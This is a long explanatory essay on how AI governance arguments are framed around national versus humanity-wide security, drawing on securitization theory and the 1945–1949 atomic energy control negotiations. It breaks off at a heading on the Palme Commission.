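# National and Shared Global Interests in AI Governance Debates

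## The different meanings of "we" in security arguments

Many arguments about AI governance concern security, and the people who make them usually speak for a "we", which may be one country, a group of allied democracies or all of humanity. An American official speaking for the United States may see a Chinese lead in AI as the main danger and restrictions on chip sales as the obvious remedy. A scientist speaking for humanity may worry more about AI systems that nobody can correct or stop, and may want Washington and Beijing to agree on common limits. The two may accept the same technical facts and still recommend opposite policies. Scientists and governments had much the same disagreement over nuclear weapons after 1945, and international relations scholars had developed most of the vocabulary for describing it before AI became a political issue.

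A *framing* is a way of presenting an issue that selects whose interests count, what the threat is and who should act. These choices correspond to three questions in an introductory text on the website E-International Relations: "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?" The answers can differ in scope. A politician can count the losses of people everywhere, name one foreign government as the threat, and argue that only their own government should act. A listener who hears that everyone's survival is at stake may wrongly assume that everyone will have a say in the response.

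Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the national "we" in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. On superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, Aschenbrenner wrote that "the United States must win". The same essays use the democratic "we" in a closing appeal to a duty towards "the free world". Bernard Baruch used the human "we" in 1946 when presenting an American plan for the international control of atomic energy to the United Nations: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" ("the quick" are the living). *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes this famous line.

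Speakers often move between these meanings. Aschenbrenner's closing appeal adds "all of humanity" after the free world, and Baruch spoke for humanity while presenting his own government's proposal. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Deogin (2024) counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of "humanity". Such counts prove little alone, since anyone advising one government will often name its interests. Deogin's better evidence is that Aschenbrenner's greatest stated fear was the theft of AI models by China or another adversary.

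### Securitization

In ordinary speech, a security threat is something dangerous. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School asked instead how people come to treat a danger as a matter of security. They argued that this happens through *securitization*, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures. They took the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language, where it means an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or a bet.

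The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 illustrates the steps. A speaker with some authority declares that something threatens a *referent object*, the thing that the speaker says must survive. Here President George W. Bush was the speaker, the United States was the referent object, and the alleged threat was Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The speaker then has to win over an audience. According to *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the research, Bush convinced a majority of Americans that the weapons existed. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde held that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", and until then the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Acceptance opens the way to measures that ordinary politics would not allow, in this case a war. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the Copenhagen School as saying that security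 "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

No such weapons turned up in Iraq. This does not contradict the theory, because audiences can accept false claims and ignore true ones. Nor does the number of deaths settle what counts as a security matter. In Deogin's hypothetical example, a country's power station kills ten people a year across the border through air pollution, and nobody expects the neighbour to bomb it. If the same country fires a missile that kills five, the neighbour may well bomb the launch site.

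Wæver thought people should avoid securitization where possible. Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, sums up this preference as "less security, more politics", meaning that people should normally handle a problem through open debate and compromise. The reason is what tends to follow a successful appeal to survival. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists effects that critics associate with such appeals, including wider executive power, secrecy, suspended rights and state violence.

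The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and *'Securitization' revisited* collects complaints that nobody can say how to measure resonance. There may also be several audiences. Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public of the case for invading Iraq but obtained Parliament's consent, which was enough. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a claim, but a policy may change for other reasons, so a speech followed by a new law is weak evidence that the speech caused the law.

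Some security arguments also involve no enemy or emergency. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish a logic of threat, in which someone is about to do harm and exceptional action is justified, from a logic of risk, in which conditions might lead to harm and the proper response is precaution. They coded 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and the press. Passages about regulation overlapped with passages about risk 66 times and with passages about an adversary once. Passages about militarization overlapped with passages about an adversary 18 times. Government bodies used both logics, depending on their mandate, while the technical organisations mostly presented AI as a danger to all humanity. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it shows that both vocabularies are in use but not whether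 either influenced policy.

### Macrosecuritization

Early securitization theory dealt mostly with states and similar groups. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver attributed this focus to the fact that such groups easily come to see one another as threats, whereas a speaker who appeals to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But they thought the theory had neglected securitization on behalf of groups larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole, which they called *macrosecuritization*. Their four examples were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror".

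The examples do not all concern humanity's survival. According to Vuori, Buzan and Wæver sorted the universal claims behind macrosecuritization into four kinds:

- inclusive claims, about the best way of life for everyone, as in Marxism or Christianity;
- exclusive claims, that one group has superior rights over the rest, as in Nazism;
- claims that something endangers the existing international order, such as the sovereignty of states;
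- claims of physical danger to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war.

Deogin reads the democratic "we" in Aschenbrenner's position as an inclusive claim that liberal values are good for all people and that the free world guards them. Someone who holds this view can sincerely believe that an American victory benefits humanity. Deogin objects that in practice the policy looks the same as a national one, as it often did during the Cold War.

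Macrosecuritization works partly by giving local quarrels a larger meaning. During the Cold War, a government could present domestic opponents as agents of world communism and so gain foreign help. The technique can fail even for a superpower. Vuori cites research on Indonesia, where the anti-communist message fitted well with local ideas of disorder, but the later message about terrorism did not.

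Vuori also points to two differences between national and global security claims. Most states have laws that give officials special powers in a national emergency, whereas an international declaration of a climate emergency does little more than recognise that the problem is serious. It is also obvious who is behind a national claim, but those who make global claims often hide their own part in them, which can lend moral weight to a narrow interest.

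### The security dilemma

Securitization takes place between a speaker and an audience. A *security dilemma* can then arise between states, as the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. In a security dilemma, one state's measures to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind, even if no state is an aggressor. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to provide for its own safety without being sure what the others intend. If one state arms itself out of caution, its neighbours cannot be sure of its motive, so they arm too, and the first state has more reason to be afraid than before.

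Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell the two apart** | The most dangerous case: arming for safety looks like arming for war, and striking first pays | The dilemma exists, but states can often protect themselves without putting others in serious danger |
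| **States can tell the two apart** | Aggression remains a problem, but peaceful states can signal their intentions and get some warning | The safest case |

Jervis's point, as an article on E-International Relations puts it, is that the lack of a world authority is constant while the security dilemma varies with time and place. AI seems to be a case where offensive and defensive postures cannot be told apart. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that it has both civilian and military uses, and a government that watches a rival build a large data centre cannot easily tell which use the rival has in mind. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack or defence.

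Deogin goes further than Jervis and argues that a government that regards supremacy in AI as essential to its survival will race even if it has no real competitor. The argument is theoretical and is not based on a historical case. A government can also make the opposite error and mistake a real threat for a misunderstanding. If a rival really does want to dominate its neighbours, restraint would only help the rival.

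### Nathan Sears on why appeals to humanity fail

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, studied when states act on a danger to everyone. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a kind of security policy that states and global institutions would carry out to protect humankind, by means including mutual restraint and resilience. In a later doctoral dissertation, Sears asked why states so seldom behave in this way.

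Sears argued that the great powers decide whether an appeal to humanity's security succeeds, because there is no world government to act for humanity. Such an appeal succeeds when the great powers agree that the danger is real and takes priority over their other concerns, and fails when they are rivals. Within each great power, two framings compete. In one, a technology or an environmental change endangers humanity, and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, another state endangers the nation, which has to keep ahead of it. Sears named three conditions that affect which framing prevails: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and aims of the domestic groups behind each framing, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. A speech about common survival therefore has little chance where the balance of power is shifting and influential groups profit from rivalry.

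Sears defines a failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action to avert it, but states do too little to reduce the danger. According to Deogin, Sears compared ten such attempts. Four counted as successes or partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause. The failures were the international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency, and the loss of biodiversity. Sears studied three cases closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

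The coding is open to dispute, and changing one or two cases matters on a list of only ten. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a colleague in the field, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as an example of great-power cooperation.

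A deeper problem is that the theory explains success by agreement among the great powers, which is nearly the same thing if success means that powerful states act together. The theory is more informative about why those states agree, but the causes differ between cases in ways that have little to do with framing. Some appeals to humanity may have succeeded because they required less. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas a ban on nuclear weapons would require several governments to give up the arms on which they rely most.

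Other researchers offer explanations in which rivalry matters less. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They conclude that policy makers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as a lasting condition of politics. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) deals with timing in the history of the bomb. Its author explains in a post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, that people disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when the weapons were new. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defence around the weapons, which made them hard to get rid of. If this explanation is right, the great powers could become friendlier and still keep the bomb.

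### Objections to the universal "we"

In Sears's theory, appeals to humanity are the more hopeful of the two framings because they can open the way to agreement among the great powers. The British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr gave reasons to distrust such appeals in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), a book about the failure of international order between the world wars, in which he attacked the belief in a natural harmony of interests among nations. Nineteenth-century Britain, with the strongest industry in the world, taught that free trade was good for everyone. After the First World War, the victors, content with the results, taught that everyone had the same interest in peace. Countries that wanted to change those results had reason to see this as a defence of the winners' position. Vuori draws on this passage of Carr to describe how leaders have used "peace and security"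 to build an ostensibly shared interest.

Carr argued that members of a dominant group can easily and sincerely mistake their own good for the general good, because the existing order does serve them. He did not mean that they are usually lying. By the same reasoning, there is cause for suspicion when a country that leads in AI proposes that the whole world halt AI development at its current level, because the halt would also preserve that country's lead.

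But Carr thought this argument had limits, because a person who sees only power behind every principle has no goal to pursue and no basis for judging anyone. He also thought that a leading power can make its order last if it concedes enough to those who gain least from it. The critique is therefore a reason to ask what the leading power is conceding, but it does not show that common interests are imaginary.

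In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) address Sears directly and raise three worries. First, speaking of a single humanity can hide that some people cause extreme dangers and others bear them, and it leaves out a history in which Europeans excluded whole peoples from the category. Second, treating distant risks as immediate threats may lead to emergency measures with no natural end. Third, security policy developed around sovereign states with enemies, so extending it to the planet may carry over its habits, along with an unspoken assumption that some world authority should apply them. They summarize the danger as "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

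Their most dramatic example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation. They see it leading to surveillance of the entire planet and pre-emptive policing. The example is only a proposal, however, and their short commentary contains no case in which a government seized power in the name of humanity's survival, although it does cite wars that liberal states have justified as protecting human life.

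Sears had similar doubts. In a September 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted smoothing over differences between communities.

The objections apply mainly to who decides and who pays, and much less to whether a danger is shared. If an AI accident or a nuclear war would kill people everywhere, people everywhere have an interest in preventing it, whichever government says so first. They can still disagree about whether that government should write the rules, inspect everyone else or exempt itself. Appeals to the national interest are open to the same suspicion, since a government that speaks for the nation may be serving a party or an industry.

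### The case for speaking as a nation

The plain defence of national framing is that governments answer to their citizens and humanity has no government. In a democracy, voters can remove leaders who fail to protect them, and courts and legislatures can check emergency powers. Nobody elects a representative of humanity, and no world legislature could refuse that representative's demands. On this view, a president who accepts limits on AI for the sake of the world risks the safety of the only people who gave the president a mandate, because a rival might break those limits. The argument is weaker for governments that citizens cannot remove, but those governments still control armies and laws, and no agreement about AI can work without them.

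Many of the people affected by a national decision have no vote in it. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* makes this point about nuclear deterrence. The present citizens of nuclear-armed states get most of whatever benefit it brings, while other countries and later generations bear much of the expected harm. A government can faithfully represent its voters and still impose a risk on everyone else.

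Writers disagree about how far the two framings exclude each other. Deogin thinks they normally compete, and that treating AI as a national security matter closes off options such as a pause in development or a single international project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that both can operate at once but find that national priorities often interfere with global ones. Belfield takes from Sears the idea that "national survival requires humanity's survival". If that is right, even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to cooperate with a rival against a danger that would kill them all. Whether it should cooperate depends on how likely the danger is, how much the government would lose if the rival pulled ahead, and whether it could detect cheating in time.

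## International control of atomic energy, 1945–1949

The United States became the first country with an atomic bomb in July 1945 and remained the only one for four years. During that time, it proposed to hand the most dangerous parts of the technology to an international body, and the Soviet Union proposed to ban the weapons. Both governments claimed to speak for mankind, and each asked the other to take the larger risk first. Neither plan came into force. Nathan Sears counted the episode among failed attempts to make states act for humanity's security.

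### The Franck Report and the scientists' campaign

Physicists raised the question of control before any bomb existed. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and begin talks. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history meant to draw lessons for AI, Bohr's appeal did little more than make Roosevelt suspect that Bohr might be a security risk.

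Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test. The report warned of a danger to every nation but argued mainly from the safety of the United States. It argued that secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science. The United States could not monopolize uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large reserves. The report added that a bigger stockpile would not help, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and America's crowded cities were easy targets. This is a security dilemma in which attack has the advantage over defense.

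The Franck Report recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. Franck and his colleagues argued that a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning would find it hard to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They believed that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a treaty. If a treaty was impossible, they argued, the United States should delay even a demonstration, so that other countries would start work on their own bombs later and the American lead would grow. A reader could therefore oppose the bombing of Japan for the sake of humanity or purely for national advantage.

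The advice did not change the decision. Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson turned him away with a false excuse, according to the Nuclear Museum. A government panel of scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Military censors later inked out parts of the report, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

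After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. By the end of 1945 they had formed several organisations, and they used a new journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to warn of the bomb's effects. Their slogan, "one world or none", meant that nations would either control the bomb together or be destroyed by it. It was also the title of a 1946 book of essays by leading physicists. Zaidi and Dafoe report a widespread belief at the time that any future major war would wipe out cities and kill millions, and people who had just lived through a world war were unusually open to radical solutions.

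The scientists had less success against the popular idea of an "atomic secret", a single piece of knowledge that Americans could guard and spies could steal. They explained that the basic science was public and the real obstacles were industrial, but opponents of international control such as General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, kept using the idea. The scientists also spent much of their energy on a domestic fight over whether the military or civilians should run the American programme. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks this left them little time to examine the plans for international control.

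Governments at first moved toward international control. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

### How the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme would have worked

The United States now needed a plan to put before the commission. The committee responsible for it, chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, turned to a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the board. The other members were Oppenheimer, its leading physicist, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks of study, the consultants set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan in *A Report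 on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious solution, a treaty banning atomic bombs, with inspectors to catch violators. Most of the work of making a bomb is the same as that of producing atomic power, so an inspector at a mine or a reactor would see much the same activity whatever the owner intended. Inspectors would also have to know as much about the technology as the people trying to deceive them, because nobody can search for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle.

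The human difficulties seemed even greater. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank, keep track of where scientists and perhaps students were working, and see industrial secrets. Few talented people would want the job. Every inspection would also call a government's good faith into question in front of its own citizens, and mutual suspicion would give governments a reason to start secret programmes. Barnard and colleagues traced these problems to national rivalry, which inspectors could not police as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves.

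Their answer was to take those plants out of national hands. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and operate:

- the mining and processing of uranium and thorium;
- the plants that separate uranium-235 and the reactors that make plutonium in quantity;
- research on atomic explosives.

Governments and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science and run small research reactors. Under licence and supervision, they could also generate power with fuel unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected the Authority's own plants to produce about half of all atomic power.

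Under international ownership, only the Authority could legally mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner meant to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The method depended on the fact that no natural material other than uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Because the Authority would do research as well as policing, its staff would stay at the front of the field and recognise new routes to a bomb.

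Barnard and colleagues also planned for the possibility that the scheme would break down. The Authority would distribute its plants among countries so that no country would gain a commanding lead if governments seized the plants on their own soil. An early warning would give the others time to respond. The scheme had no strong penalties and, as a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, it depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

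The weakest technical point of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was "denaturing", which meant adding other isotopes to reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. The consultants acknowledged that a country could undo the process, but guessed that the country would need two or three years to turn one power reactor's fuel into a few weapons. Within weeks other scientists criticised the idea as impractical. So did Groves, although he had signed the letter recommending the report. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that relying on denaturing was misguided, and perhaps foreseeably so.

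Acheson's committee had instructions to study the safeguards "necessary to protect this Government", so its plan would have ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs only gradually. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, ending with how to build the bomb. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival one year of a five-year effort. It deliberately left open when the United States would stop making bombs, so the Soviet government could not tell how long the monopoly would last.

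### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and conservatives, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and made several changes, some intended to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that if it failed, "we have damned every man to be the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

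| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mines and plants** | The Authority owns all dangerous activities, including mining | The Authority has a smaller role, and private industry mines and refines the ore | No international ownership |
| **Violations** | An illegal mine or plant warns other countries in time to act | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |
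| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up in stages, with no fixed date | The United States keeps them through the early stages, which begin with a survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch made the veto the central issue. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block its decisions, and Baruch did not want a violator to be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet government feared losing the veto because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Without a veto, the majority could declare the Soviet Union in violation and approve the use of force against it. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation, thought that any international authority would probably be American in reality.

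Several Americans, including Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, thought the quarrel over the veto pointless. They reasoned that war was the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty, and that a UN veto could not stop other countries from fighting. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had told the public so often that the veto issue was vital that he could hardly compromise on it. The same reasoning implies that the veto gave the Soviet Union little protection from an American attack, although the Soviet Union could use it to deny such an attack UN approval.

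The punishment Baruch had in mind for violators could include atomic attack. American officials thought a treaty without penalties would mean giving up their strongest weapon in return for a promise. But only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, so in practice the threat to punish violators came from the United States.

The order of steps mattered more in practice than the veto. Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union's two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards first, and the Americans could then decide whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could withdraw after the survey and lose little.

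A survey might also have shown American bombers where to strike. American planners had great trouble choosing Soviet targets because they had little intelligence about the country, and several generals favoured a preventive attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or lose its nuclear sites to atomic bombs. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later co-wrote the Russell–Einstein Manifesto against nuclear war, called for threatening war as part of a plan for world peace. These proposals support Hobson and Corry's worry that appeals to humanity's survival can justify extreme violence, though no American government adopted them. The United States probably could not have carried them out, since it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

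Gromyko's timetable would have put the United States at risk instead. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and many officials believed that only the bomb could deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The Soviet plan required it to destroy its bombs within three months. The plan called violations a "crime against humanity" but left enforcement on Soviet territory to Soviet law. Historians believe that Moscow never expected Washington to accept the proposal and put it forward for propaganda.

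Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already deteriorating over Eastern Europe, Iran and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating partly for propaganda. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto because the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

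The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks. The first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. One war plan had assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The talks dragged on until the Soviet test, according to *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

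### Why the talks failed

Some critics see the Baruch Plan as an American monopoly presented as a plan for the good of all countries. The plan's order of steps and the conduct of the talks support this view. Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and American negotiators took care that the Soviet Union would be blamed if the talks failed. Yet every sign suggests that the Acheson–Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal, and its scheme would eventually have ended the American monopoly. E. H. Carr's point that powerful countries sincerely confuse their own good with the general good fits the report better than an accusation of fraud does. The distinction made little difference to the Soviet Union, which could not verify American motives and had to judge the plan by its terms.

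Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement, because historians believe that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. After August 1945 he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race and opposed foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin's refusal was partly a response to what he expected of the Americans, and nobody can say what he would have done if he had expected something else. The Soviet records are also much less well studied than the American ones.

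Another explanation is that mistrust and the sequence of steps defeated a workable bargain, but Zaidi and Dafoe give reasons to doubt that one existed. The Soviet Union could not have tolerated inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States, because they would have exposed it to attack, and weaker inspections would have missed a secret programme. Because only the United States had bombs, every timetable would have left one side vulnerable during the transition. More trust would have made that vulnerability easier to bear but would not have removed it.

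Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. They argue that clearer thinking and better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, but that much larger changes might have, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, military parity between the two powers, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. The conclusion is plausible, but a single case cannot show which cause mattered most.

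The appeal to humanity still helped turn international control from a physicists' idea into official American policy in less than a year, and the resulting proposals went further than anything governments were considering for other weapons. But it mostly affected what governments were willing to propose. The United States and the Soviet Union each decided what risks to take based on their own security.

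### Disagreement and lock-in

Sears attributed such failures to great-power rivalry. Matthew Rendall builds on that work in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* but puts more weight on timing. In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall describes Truman as "only half persuaded" of the case for international control, and thinks Stalin never considered it. The bomb is thus an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people agree on a technology's dangers too late to control it easily.

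The opportunity passed quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe report fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Their history also suggests refining Rendall's account. Many people in 1945 and 1946 did believe that atomic war would be catastrophic, but officials differed from the scientists mainly over how soon the danger would come. Groves thought that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium for a quick programme, and most policymakers did not look more than a decade ahead, so the US government had little reason to trade away a monopoly it expected to last.

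Rendall's other argument explains why states kept nuclear weapons after almost everyone recognised the danger. People widely believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence ever failed. In any given year, failure is unlikely. Surveys from the Cold War and since have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. They regard it as a distant danger they can do nothing about, and leaders with short terms in office have the same reason to leave it to their successors. This part of the argument does not depend on hostility between the great powers, but Rendall may underrate the role hostility played, since governments fear disarmament chiefly because a rival might cheat.

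### What AI governance writers take from the case

People have long looked to the Baruch Plan for lessons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the history as preparation for the second round of American–Soviet talks on strategic arms in the 1970s. Writers on AI now do the same. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy, and found that they often used it for purposes other than finding a model to copy. Some writers borrowed concepts such as deterrence, some looked for mistakes to avoid, and some cited the plans of 1946 as proof that governments can seriously consider radical ideas.

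Writers draw different lessons from the plan's failure, depending on how they explain it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they warn that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* suggests that a single powerful monopoly over superintelligence may be much less feasible than partial, targeted measures. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, instead revive the idea of international control, arguing that new technologies may require solutions as ambitious as those of 1946.

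The comparison between atomic energy and AI is weakest on warning signs, the cleverest part of the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. An unlicensed uranium mine could serve as a warning because the ore had few important uses outside atomic energy. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip, which is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. But AI already has uses throughout the economy, so a large stock of chips does not show what their owner intends. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material. Anyone who obtains the file of numbers that defines a trained model can also copy it, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

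Nuclear technology and AI also differ in ownership. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so an agreement between them could in principle have covered nearly all of it. Private companies lead AI development, so an international authority modelled on the 1946 plan would have to take over, or at least license, the most valuable activities of some of the world's largest firms. By contrast, the atomic power industry that Baruch wanted to protect barely existed at the time.

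Governments also have trouble measuring one another's strength in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, which would make it hard to agree on equal limits and easier for both to expect to win a war. The difference from the 1940s is one of degree, since in January 1946 American war planners assumed that they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. But secrecy caused that mistake, and a look inside the storerooms would have corrected it, whereas nobody yet has an equally simple way to measure what an AI system can do.

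Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that would make an agreement on AI harder. Talks on atomic control began after two cities had been destroyed, whereas the risk of accidents with AI can seem theoretical or far-fetched. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but they saw no comparable point at which further progress in AI would stop bringing an advantage. Other differences would make an agreement easier. Writing in 2021, they judged that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed than in 1946 and that the powers knew far more about one another. No country has a monopoly on AI like the American monopoly on the bomb, so negotiators would not face quite the same problem of asking one side to disarm while the other opened its territory.

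## Common security in the 1980s and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty

After the Baruch Plan failed, the people who warned that nuclear weapons endangered all humanity were mostly outside government. Two later efforts to base policy on shared survival did produce treaties. In the 1980s American and Soviet leaders took up the idea of *common security*, which holds that rivals who can destroy each other can be safe only together. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Thirty years later, 122 states adopted a treaty banning all nuclear weapons, but every nuclear-armed state rejected it.

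### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Bertrand Russell and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, had made the basic argument in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). The new hydrogen bombs could be 2,500 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and their fallout could drift far beyond the target. The signatories thought a war with many such bombs might end the human race, so neither bloc could win it and both needed to ask how to prevent it. They asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism and think of themselves "only as members of a biological species".

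The signatories did not think banning the bombs would be enough. Once a war began, they argued, both sides would build hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised, because a side without them would lose. They saw abolishing war as the only lasting remedy, which would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". They still welcomed an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as a first step, since it would reduce each side's fear of a surprise attack. They also recognised that their appeal to "mankind" had a weakness, because the term is abstract and people hardly grasp that they and their children are in danger.

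Russell wanted signatures from scientists of both capitalist and communist views, according to McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. The eleven signatories agreed to speak simply as human beings, but two of them signed with reservations that reflected Cold War divisions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist, would renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which left room for revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any reduction of arms be balanced, a common Western concern.

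### The Palme Commission

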